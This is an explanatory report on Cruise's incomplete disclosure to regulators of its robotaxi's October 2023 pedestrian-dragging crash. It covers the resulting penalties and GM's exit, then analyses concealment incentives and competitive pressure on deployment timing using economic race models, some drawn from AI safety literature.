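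In the meeting, the video repeatedly froze or went blank. At least two participants also recalled that Wood once paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Either Wood or an NHTSA official then said that a car should never move while a person is trapped under it. Quinn Emanuel thinks this referred to the rescue, when emergency crews wanted the car kept still. But officials could easily have concluded that the car had never moved with the pedestrian under it, and nobody from Cruise corrected that impression. Andrew Rubenstein, a company lawyer who attended, told a colleague afterward that the meeting had gone "as well as it could," but that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

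As the meeting ended, NHTSA sent Cruise a link for uploading the video, and Cruise uploaded it less than three hours later. On October 13, an NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only by watching the video. Cruise's staff had planned to use that conversation to complain that NHTSA was opening an investigation without first asking for more information.

**The DMV and the highway patrol.** At 8:28 a.m., Estrada emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the second movement. The talking points for the 11:30 a.m. meeting also left it out, although Fenrick and Wood had discussed it while preparing for NHTSA.

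DMV officials maintain that the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended believe that Wood played, or tried to play, the full version, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's own security analysts examined Wood's computer and could not settle the question. Wood apologized to Raman for "the bandwidth issues" as soon as the meeting ended, so Cruise did not invent the connection trouble later as an excuse. Some employees suggested that officials had looked away from the screen in shock. Nobody told the DMV that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and Quinn Emanuel reasonably calls the argument over the video "beside the point." At most, Wood may have mentioned that the car sought a minimal risk condition, but officials could not have inferred from this that a person was underneath it.

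Minutes later, Fenrick told Raman in a message quoted in the report that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved" after running over the pedestrian. Other employees heard, some second-hand, that a colleague who had been in the meeting felt lucky the DMV had not noticed. From then on, at least two senior people had reason to think the plan had failed, but no one called the DMV back.

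Jose Alvarado of Cruise's government affairs team called Ashlyn Kong, the CPUC's lead analyst for autonomous vehicles, and followed talking points that omitted the dragging. He told Quinn Emanuel that he offered to play the full video and that Kong declined. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), Kong swore that he made no such offer and that he told her the car had "immediately stopped" and contacted remote assistance.

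Quinn Emanuel favors Alvarado's account because Cruise employees mentioned an offer in internal messages before the dispute arose. Those messages show what the employees believed, but they may have relied on Alvarado, who was the person on the call. Quinn Emanuel did not interview Kong.

Kong asked on October 18 whether there was any more relevant information, and Alvarado told her a video was coming. Cruise sent it the next day, the deadline for answering a formal data request. The accompanying written answer described the car "pulling out of the lane" but still did not mention that a person was underneath it.

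Cruise again did not bring up the dragging in its afternoon meeting with San Francisco's transportation, police and fire departments, but this time the video played without trouble, as many as six times. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four employees there had never seen the full video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning." Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* cites a source who said that some of the staff who briefed officials had learned of the dragging "on the fly" in this way.

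This meeting is good evidence that Cruise had not ordered its staff to lie, particularly because its executives distrusted the transportation agency and feared that it would leak the video. It was also another warning to Cruise that NHTSA and the DMV had probably not seen the second movement. People who saw the whole recording asked about that movement immediately, and neither agency had asked about it that morning.

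### How the dragging stayed out of the written reports

Cruise filed its one-day report 57 minutes after NHTSA received the full video. Quinn Emanuel emphasizes that Cruise left these reports largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He drafted the account and sent it at 11:30 a.m. to Fenrick, Rubenstein and the communications director, Erik Moser.

Koopman points out that Fenrick and Moser both approved the draft, which makes the paralegal a poor explanation. Rubenstein passed on edits from the government affairs team, which added that the pedestrian had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane, changed "launching" to "deflecting," and removed a line about the car being undamaged. So several people went through the wording closely, and none raised the dragging. Two were lawyers who, that morning, had discussed the car moving again, either in writing or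 in a meeting with a note-taker.

Some employees said they thought the narrative had to cover only the collision itself. That is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's instruction to describe "post-crash details." The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation at the time, also disagreed. After the DMV's suspension, Rubenstein drafted another defense for a staff meeting. He wrote that the report was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video in the morning meeting. But on October 3 he had written in a message that the video cut out before the car moved again. Fenrick approved this draft as well, but Cruise did not use it.

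The ten-day report went wrong through more ordinary mistakes. The paralegal could decide alone whether anything had changed and needed approval only to add something. He asked three colleagues whether there were any updates and, "in particular, any status on the ped." One of them, who dealt with the police, answered "Unfortunately no." He meant that he had no news of the pedestrian's medical condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. The paralegal checked the incident database, saw nothing new and told NHTSA that there were "no updates," although Forbes had reported the dragging several days earlier. No lawyer seems to have read the report before he filed it.

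Cruise finally included the dragging in its 30-day report, filed on November 2 or 3, after General Motors pressed it to. Bleich asked for an account that was "complete and accurate." Rubenstein initially resisted, arguing that the forthcoming recall notice would cover the dragging.

### How the DMV found out

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. On October 10, it asked Cruise for nine-camera footage running from a minute before the impact until police had the car disabled. Cruise missed the deadline. On October 13, it showed the department a nine-minute video from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. An official objected that this was not the video they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera version. Cruise uploaded the full video that day, ten days after giving it to NHTSA.

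At a meeting on October 16, DMV and highway patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them. One told the company it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts. Raman later reported that a highway patrol official felt "punked," but she believed she had repaired the relationship. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Within half an hour of the suspension, Cruise published a blog post that finally described the dragging publicly. It also claimed that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video." Kong called this inaccurate, because the CPUC had received the video only in response to its data request. Cruise had reason to know this, because about an hour before the post went up, Raman had asked whether Cruise had proactively shared the video with the CPUC, and Alvarado had answered, "No, we didn't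 share, but we did offer."

### Quinn Emanuel's verdict and its critics

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The firm concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Cruise accepted all the firm's conclusions and acknowledged that it had failed to update its press statement.

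Quinn Emanuel's main argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day and answered the city's questions honestly, which would make little sense if it meant to hide the dragging from the DMV. This is strong evidence against a plan to suppress the video, but much weaker evidence against the simpler possibility that employees noticed officials had missed the dragging and chose not to point it out. The firm says the employees' relief after the DMV meeting does not prove intent "in the first instance," but this leaves open what they intended afterward. Axios reported the finding as though the firm had established that nobody intentionally deceived regulators, when it had found only that the evidence to date did not prove anyone had.

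Koopman doubted that internet trouble had disrupted the meetings with regulators at just the point that mattered, and he criticized Quinn Emanuel for not asking outsiders about it. Messages sent that day make the trouble believable, and the three affected briefings all took place within about two hours, with Wood playing the video from home each time. Koopman's criticism of Quinn Emanuel is stronger. The firm interviewed no regulators, so it had interviews from only one side about which video the DMV saw and whether Alvarado offered one to the CPUC, the two most disputed matters. It also could not speak to some of the contractors who had been at the scene or at the remote assistance center, partly because Cruise had since laid off about a quarter of its staff.

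The firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. Smith noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about General Motors' own, and almost nothing about the two companies' communications with each other. This omission matters because Cruise disclosed the dragging in the 30-day report under pressure from General Motors. The public cannot tell when General Motors learned of the dragging, or why its pressure came only a month later. Smith also objected to the heavy redactions in the engineering appendix, and to talk of Cruise "restoring" trust, which he thought assumed that Cruise had earned trust in the first place.

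Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, was harsher about the company as a whole. She called Cruise "the bull in a china shop" and recalled that people in her field had expected it to have the worst accident, in remarks to a radio reporter excerpted in George Mason University's *NPR* (2024). Her remarks came after the incident and concern Cruise's reputation more than anyone's intentions in October 2023. Koopman cites her commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report when he criticizes the failure to pass information from remote assistance to the crisis team.

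That failure explains why Cruise's leaders did not know at midnight that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but not why they stayed silent about it after 6:45 a.m. Cruise later contradicted Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent when it admitted in a criminal settlement that it had filed a false report with intent to influence a federal investigation.

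## The penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxi service

Four agencies acted against Cruise between October 2023 and November 2024. The DMV took away its driverless permits, and the other three imposed fines totaling $2,112,500. Only the Justice Department brought a charge that alleged intent.

| Date | Agency | Legal ground | Intent required? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 24, 2023 | DMV | Unsafe vehicles; misrepresented safety information; unreasonable risk in testing | None stated | Both driverless permits suspended, with no end date |
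| June 20, 2024 | CPUC | Misleading the commission by omission | No | $112,500 and extra collision reporting |
| Sept 26, 2024 | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | None stated | $1.5 million and two years of reporting |
| Nov 2024 | Justice Department | False record in a federal investigation | Yes | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |

### The DMV suspension

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) lists two separate grounds for suspending Cruise's deployment permit. The first is that the vehicles were not safe for the public. The department reasoned that the car had increased the risk of injury by pulling over with a person underneath, and that Cruise's vehicles therefore "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian. The wording was tentative, and the department based its finding against the whole fleet on a single event. But within two weeks,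 Cruise itself listed all its driverless systems as defective in a recall.

The second ground was misrepresentation. The DMV treated Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover maneuver at the October 3 meeting as enough to establish this, because the omission made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. The order also repeats the department's disputed claim that the video ended early, but this ground does not depend on that claim.

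The department suspended the driverless testing permit under different rules. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites an act or omission that made testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and a practice dangerous enough to require immediate suspension. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. It could request a hearing on the deployment permit within five days, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime, and police could impound any car that operated under the suspended permit. To get the permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the problems.

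The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, which meant they could be reinstated. Some news stories, including ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*, incorrectly report that the DMV revoked Cruise's license. Cruise went further than the order required and paused all its operations in the United States, including cars with human drivers.

### The CPUC settlement

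The DMV's decision automatically ended Cruise's paid service in California, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)'s *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2024) lists Cruise's passenger programs as suspended from the same day. In its own case, the CPUC ordered Cruise on December 1, 2023, to explain why it should not be penalized for withholding information about the dragging and for claiming in its blog post that it had shared information proactively.

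The main charge against Cruise was under the California Public Utilities Commission's Rule 1.1, which forbids misleading the commission or its staff. The commission cited earlier court and commission decisions to argue that a company can break this rule unintentionally by leaving out facts essential to understanding an event. Cruise later conceded that its intent was irrelevant to whether it had violated the rule.

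The commission counted 15 days of withholding, from October 3 to October 18, and fined Cruise $7,500 for each. Kachwala and Shepardson of Reuters described the total of $112,500 as the maximum allowable. It was the maximum under a provision for passenger carriers, which lets the commission fine a carrier instead of suspending or revoking its permit. The December order had also cited a section with penalties of up to $100,000 per offense per day, which would have come to $1.5 million over the same period. But that section covers public utilities, and applies only where the law provides no other penalty, so the commission may not have been able to use it against Cruise.

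Cruise had at first offered $75,000, according to SFist (2024), and raised its offer during a hearing in February 2024. After Cruise proposed a settlement, the California Public Utilities Commission postponed the evidentiary hearing originally scheduled for that date and instead questioned the company about its offer.

San Francisco's transportation agency opposed the deal in *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024). It argued that the commission should not rely solely on reports that Cruise had commissioned, and that the settlement contained no account of the crash or of what Cruise had told regulators. It wanted standards for handing over complete video and audio, which it considered the best evidence of whether a company's account was accurate. The city also objected that Quinn Emanuel had used the city's meeting with Cruise as evidence of Cruise's good faith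 toward regulators in general.

The commission approved the settlement on June 20, 2024. Cruise promised additional data on collisions, according to *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024). The commission declined to investigate independently, so Jose Alvarado and Ashlyn Kong never testified at a hearing about their telephone call, and their contradictory accounts of whether he offered her the video remain unresolved.

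### NHTSA's consent order

NHTSA's case concerned the two written reports in which Cruise left out the dragging. In the consent order, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise agreed to the order "to administratively resolve these issues." The order contains no admission that the assertion was true and no explanation of why Cruise left the dragging out. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

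The $1.5 million penalty seems to be roughly the maximum that the daily rate allowed for the October 2 crash alone, though it was far below the legal ceiling of about $131.6 million for a related series of violations. Cruise left the one-day report uncorrected for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23. At $26,315 a day for each, the maximum comes to about $1.42 million. NHTSA did not publish its method, and it could perhaps have counted more violations, particularly in the four older reports.

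The reporting terms were more demanding than the fine. Within 60 days, Cruise had to submit a plan for complying with the Standing General Order. It also had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on:

- the number of vehicles, the miles they drove and how they operated, broken down by zip code
- software updates expected to affect the cars' driving
- known traffic violations, including those Cruise observed itself and police did not cite
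- the measures and thresholds Cruise used to decide whether to expand its operations or cut them back

Cruise had to tell NHTSA in advance what results would make it shrink its fleet. NHTSA did not set these thresholds, although it had a say in which measures Cruise reported. Cruise also had to meet with the agency every quarter, with General Motors attending.

### The criminal charge

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise in November 2024 with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Prosecutors and Cruise settled the case through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government does not pursue the charge as long as the company keeps its promises. Cruise admitted the charge,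 paid $500,000, and agreed to set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year for three years.

The prosecutors attributed their leniency mainly to Cruise's cooperation. The company had investigated itself and published the findings, made witnesses available, and shared some documents it could have withheld as legally privileged. It had also parted ways with the employees it identified as responsible.

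### Two findings on intent

Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted that conclusion but later admitted to a crime that requires intent. The two positions are hard to reconcile, though they conflict less directly than they first seem to.

Quinn Emanuel mostly assessed Cruise's conduct over several days, especially the meetings at which Cruise tried to convey what had happened by playing the video. The prosecutors largely agreed with the law firm about the meetings. They accepted that Cruise's employees had tried to show NHTSA the whole video, that technical trouble had cut it off and that Cruise had sent the agency a full copy the same day. The charge concerned one document, the written report, which Cruise did not correct at its next opportunity.

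The offense is also broader than "mislead." An employee who left out the dragging to make the crash look less serious would have intended to influence the investigation, even if he expected NHTSA to watch the video eventually. Under federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime committed by an employee who was doing his job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that Cruise's leaders had decided to deceive anyone.

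The admission establishes that Cruise, as a company, accepted criminal responsibility for a false report made with intent, but not who had that intent. The department's announcement names no employee as responsible, and no court heard the evidence. Companies also have strong reasons to accept such an agreement whatever they think of the facts, since a trial is expensive and a conviction can be ruinous. Still, the admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's finding where the two conflict. Cruise was the firm's client, whereas it made the admission against its own interest, to investigators who could compel evidence.

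Investors in General Motors have also tried to prove intent, in a suit claiming that Cruise exaggerated what its cars could do and then played down the crash. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) reported that in March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar found it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder had misdirected investors "to cover up the truth." But at that stage, a judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case can proceed.

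The court dismissed General Motors and its executives from the suit in February 2026. The remaining claims against them concerned statements they had not made, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, the firm that defended them. Cruise is still a defendant, and in September 2026 it was arguing that the lead investors had no standing to sue (Law360, *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*).

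### The wider losses and General Motors' exit

Cruise paid the pedestrian a settlement reported at $8 million or more, nearly four times its three fines combined. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another cofounder resigned (Claims Journal, 2024), and the company laid off about 24 percent of its staff.

General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists some of the financial losses. Cruise recorded charges of $529 million in 2023 in connection with the pause. It recorded another $631 million in June 2024, when it indefinitely postponed the Origin, a shuttle designed without a steering wheel, and $522 million that December, when General Motors stopped funding robotaxis. The charges total about $1.68 billion, though much of that is write-downs of past investment rather than new spending.

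Cruise tried to return in April 2024 with a small fleet of human-driven cars in Phoenix, and by November it was running supervised cars there and in Dallas. That month, Waymo was providing more than 150,000 driverless trips a week, by its own count, as reported in Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Cruise, which had been Waymo's closest rival in San Francisco a year earlier, still had no driverless service in California.

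General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. Claims Journal (2025) gives heavy development costs as the reason. The company's announcement referred to the time and money needed to expand the service and to growing competition among robotaxi companies. Press reports at the time put General Motors' total spending on Cruise at more than $10 billion. In February 2025, General Motors bought out Cruise's remaining outside shareholders for what it called an insignificant amount, began closing down the robotaxi operation and moved the engineers to driver assistance and automated driving for private cars.

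The evidence suggests that the exit was only partly a consequence of the October 2023 crash and its aftermath. Cruise went more than a year without driverless operation while Waymo expanded, which must have made the business harder to justify. But Cruise was also losing a great deal of money before the crash, and General Motors gave cost as its reason for leaving. General Motors might have left eventually even if Cruise had been candid, or if the crash had never happened.

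### What became of the two agreements

When General Motors ended the robotaxi service, both federal agreements had little left to apply to. Cruise had promised prosecutors a safety compliance program only a month earlier. NHTSA's order bound Cruise's parent companies and successors, so it would still apply if General Motors absorbed Cruise, but with no cars on the road, there was little to put in the quarterly reports on mileage and traffic violations. The agency never learned whether Cruise would have reduced its fleet when it crossed one of its own thresholds.

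The consent order's basic term ended on September 26, 2026. NHTSA could have extended it by up to a year by giving Cruise written reasons at least 30 days beforehand, but there is no public sign that it did. The prosecution agreement should run until November 2027, and there is no public sign that prosecutors have ended it early or revived the charge.

General Motors itself signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2015 for concealing a defective ignition switch, and a judge dismissed the case in 2018 at the government's request, according to Insurance Journal's *Government Ends Criminal Case Over GM Handling of Ignition Switch Defect* (2018). If Cruise's agreement follows the same course, a court will dismiss the charge in late 2027 or soon afterward.

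### When concealment pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be before it gives a company a financial reason to disclose. Let B be the cost of disclosing a bad fact, through lost business and closer scrutiny. A company that conceals the fact avoids this cost unless someone finds out, which happens with probability p. It then bears B anyway, along with fines F and a further loss T, the permits and trust it loses because it concealed. On average, concealment pays when

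B > p(B + F + T)

Suppose disclosure would have cost Cruise $50 million (an invented figure, since nobody has published an estimate), the chance of discovery was one in two, and F was the $2.1 million Cruise actually paid in fines. Concealment then has a lower expected cost than disclosure if half the sum of $52.1 million and T is less than $50 million. To deter concealment, T must exceed $47.9 million.

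The result depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Rearranging the formula gives the loss of permits and trust needed to deter concealment:

T > B(1 − p)/p − F

| Chance of discovery | T needed to deter concealment |
|---|---|
| 10% | $447.9 million |
| 25% | $147.9 million |
| 50% | $47.9 million |
| 75% | $14.6 million |
| 90% | $3.5 million |

If fines had been the only penalty, concealment would have been profitable on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 96 percent. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, the fines would have had to reach $50 million, roughly 24 times what Cruise paid, to remove that profit.

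The calculation describes an incentive but is a poor account of what Cruise's staff were thinking. They gave NHTSA the full video on the first day, which made discovery almost certain, so a company following this calculation would have disclosed the dragging that morning. The formula also leaves out what a company may gain from a few more weeks of normal business, even if it expects to be found out. Cruise's fleet kept running in San Francisco for three weeks after the crash.

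T is also easy to overestimate, because it includes only what Cruise lost by concealing the dragging, beyond what an honest company would have lost after the same crash. The DMV's first ground for suspension, that the cars were unsafe, would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting. If the department would have suspended the permits anyway, most of the loss from the suspension belongs in B. The incentive to be candid is then weaker, both because disclosure leads to larger losses and because the extra penalty for concealment is smaller.

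### Were the fines too small?

Press critics considered the penalties lenient. SFist called the CPUC's penalty "a mere $112,500," and Courthouse News described the criminal settlement as relatively light punishment. The CPUC settlement did not allow Cruise to resume robotaxi service, although The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* suggested that the company was paying to return to the road. The CPUC could not lift the DMV's suspension, and it had not restored Cruise's authority to carry passengers.

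Losing the permits was arguably the main penalty. The three fines came to about an eighth of 1 percent of the $1.68 billion in charges that Cruise recorded after the crash. If the concealment caused even a tenth of the $529 million charge in 2023, that share alone exceeded the $47.9 million threshold for even odds of discovery. If the chance of discovery was only 10 percent, however, the concealment would have had to account for about 85 percent of that charge to pass the corresponding threshold.

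The total cost to Cruise was probably large enough to frighten other robotaxi companies, but that does not make the fines adequate. A permit suspension punishes the crash and the concealment together, and a company that expects to lose its permits either way has little reason to volunteer the facts. Only agencies that issue permits can suspend them, and NHTSA does not issue any. At its daily penalty rate, NHTSA could not have fined Cruise anywhere near $50 million for leaving two reports uncorrected for about a month.

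Prosecutors have obtained far larger sums from companies that withheld safety information. General Motors paid $900 million under its 2015 agreement, in which, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, it admitted failing to disclose the ignition defect to NHTSA and misleading consumers. It also had to accept an independent monitor, which Cruise's announced terms did not include. The defect was linked to 124 deaths and the government also charged wire fraud, so a similar penalty for a single non-fatal crash would be unlikely. Still, the prospect of a substantial fine for the omission itself would have given Cruise a reason to disclose the missing information on October 3, even if it expected the DMV to suspend its permits either way.

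## How competition can push companies to deploy too early

The size of the penalties for a crash also affects a company's decision about whether its cars are ready to drive without a safety driver. By waiting, the company certainly loses revenue and may lose customers, but launching too soon harms it only if a car hurts someone. In economic terms, a launch is premature if waiting longer would prevent more harm to everyone affected than the delay would cause. A company without rivals can misjudge this too, but competition gives companies extra reasons to hurry.

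### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious reason a company might deploy too early is to gain the advantages of being first. Robotaxi companies enter the market city by city, and the first to arrive can collect local driving data and get riders used to its app. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe similar advantages for AI companies in general. They also note that a company arriving second can build on the leader's research and wait for clearer rules, and they limit their analysis to markets where being first is at least moderately valuable. It is debatable whether the robotaxi market meets that condition, because a rider can install a second app in a minute and the first company may struggle to keep its customers.

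Companies also compete for investment, even when they operate in different cities, and this adds to the pressure. Investors can count new cities and paid rides much more easily than they can judge how the software would handle a rare collision. Managers who need more funding therefore have reason to work on what investors can see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal paper on advanced AI, similarly argues that managers' incentives probably favor short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

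Companies also bear only part of the harm they cause. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a defective brake part, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' owners. Unless courts or regulators make a company pay for harm to outsiders, the company has too little reason to prevent that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about AI developers. Even a monopolist would have this problem, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI labs, treats harm to outsiders separately from competition between labs.

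Passengers can't correct the problem by choosing the safer company, because they can't tell which company is safer. A passenger who takes ten smooth rides learns almost nothing about a failure that happens once in ten million miles. A company that spends an extra year reducing such failures therefore can't easily charge more for its rides.

Finally, a crash by one company can damage trust in all of them. The careless company then bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, and careful companies may bear the rest.

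### A two-company example

Suppose two companies are preparing to launch in the same city, and each can be careful or fast. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, each company earns 50 if both are careful or both are fast. If only one is fast, it earns 80 and the careful one earns 20. But going fast adds a 10 percent chance of an incident that costs the company D, which lowers its expected earnings by a tenth of D.

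| One company's expected earnings | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, any D | 50 | 20 |
| Fast, D = 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Fast, D = 400 | 40 | 10 |

Whatever its rival does, a company that goes fast gains 30 in extra business and loses a tenth of D, so going fast is more profitable only when D is below 300. At D = 200, going fast earns 10 more than being careful. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 30 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At D = 400, being careful earns 10 more, so both companies stay careful and earn 50 each. The race can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

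Liability raises D, but only as far as the company expects to pay. If D is 400 but the company thinks it has an even chance of concealing its role and paying nothing, it expects an incident to cost only 200, so it goes fast. Limited funds also weaken the deterrent, because a company worth 250 cannot lose 400. Insurance can remove the deterrent altogether if careful and fast companies pay the same premium, but not if the insurer checks how each company operates and charges accordingly.

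Losing a permit also raises D, and a regulator can suspend a permit without waiting for a lawsuit. This threat is weaker against a company that expects to fail unless it is first. Suppose a fast company takes the whole market from a careful rival, so that it earns 100 and the rival earns nothing. Going fast then earns the company an extra 50, and D has to exceed 500 to deter it.

Verified safety measures can reduce the business a company wins by going fast. Suppose inspectors certify the careful company, and enough riders and city officials prefer it that it earns 35 to a fast rival's 65. Going fast now wins only 15, so verification alone keeps both companies careful whenever D is above 150, including at D = 200.

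Damage to the whole industry's reputation doesn't help in the same way. If each incident also makes the other company lose 100, both still go fast at D = 200, because neither can prevent its rival's incidents by slowing down. Each ends up with 20 instead of 30.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the other company will cooperate. The other four are payoffs: a large gain when both companies are careful, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a bad outcome when both race. In the original example at D = 200, trust doesn't make cooperation more likely, because going fast has a higher payoff even when the rival is certain to be careful.

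Trust between the companies matters if exploiting a careful rival is less profitable. Suppose the fast company earns 65 instead of 80 against a careful one, which still earns 20. At D = 200, each company now prefers to be careful if the other is careful and fast if the other is fast. A company can expect to do better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Inspections can supply that confidence even if riders ignore them. Askell and colleagues cite the US nuclear industry's own inspection body as a relatively successful example, and suggest that it may work because a government regulator can monitor the program and impose sanctions.

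### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each of the n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

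A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has to balance two effects. Cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

with s never above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

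The surprising result concerns information. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its safety level according to its lead. With these values, a leader 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when all capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability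 and µ is high.

Robotaxis do not fit some of these assumptions well. Several companies can share a market, and a crash does not harm them all equally. Still, a close rival plausibly endangers safety more than a distant one. The result on information concerns how capable the teams are, not what precautions they take, so it is not an argument against publishing crash data.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. It finds that hiding progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Its model lets two companies react to each other over time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once. Each company chooses how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that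 ends all their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and at levels in between, either racing or restraint can last.

In the two-company example, if going fast added only a 5 percent chance of an incident, D would have to exceed 600 to deter a company from doing so. Robotaxi companies may therefore race hardest when each thinks a serious crash is unlikely.

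In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that can each launch a technology now or test it first and launch later, and they say the model also applies to autonomous vehicles. Whichever company launches first keeps a larger share of the market. Suppose the technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, a safe launch earns as much as an unsafe one loses, and future earnings count as much as present ones. Suppose also that testing is perfect and the correlation between the two companies' risks is 0.5. By their formulas, both companies wait if the first to launch would keep less than about 65 percent of the market, and both launch early if it would keep more than about 81 percent. Between those shares, each launches early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call "fear of missing out."

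They also found that competition may make companies wait too long when testing before launch is unreliable, because each hopes to learn from the other's launch. Both results assume that companies soon learn from a launch whether the technology is safe, which is optimistic for robotaxis. Cruise's cars drove about five million miles before a flaw in their collision software led one of them to drag a pedestrian.

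The number of competitors matters in several models. Baumann and Heine, in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, found that companies racing for a monopoly launch earlier, and with more undetected defects, as more of them join. This happens even though the only people at risk in their model are buyers, who estimate the danger correctly and pay less for a riskier product. They conclude that slowing such races may require courts to award damages that exceed the harm done. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed.

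Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, give a reason for caution about heavier liability. They used data from the US car market to model one company developing autonomous vehicles. In the model, making the company pay a larger share of all crash damage led to safer cars in the long run but delayed their launch and reduced early spending on safety. Holding it liable only for cars below a set safety standard worked better, as did requiring cars to meet a minimum safety standard before launch. Since the modeled company has no rivals, the results don't show how much of that delay would usefully offset competitive pressure to launch too early.

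### Do people behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people act as companies in a race. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

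The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the most reliable predictor was the rival's last move. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. In the full analysis, the effect of race position after two safe choices was barely significant, and only when the researchers accounted for each player's first move.

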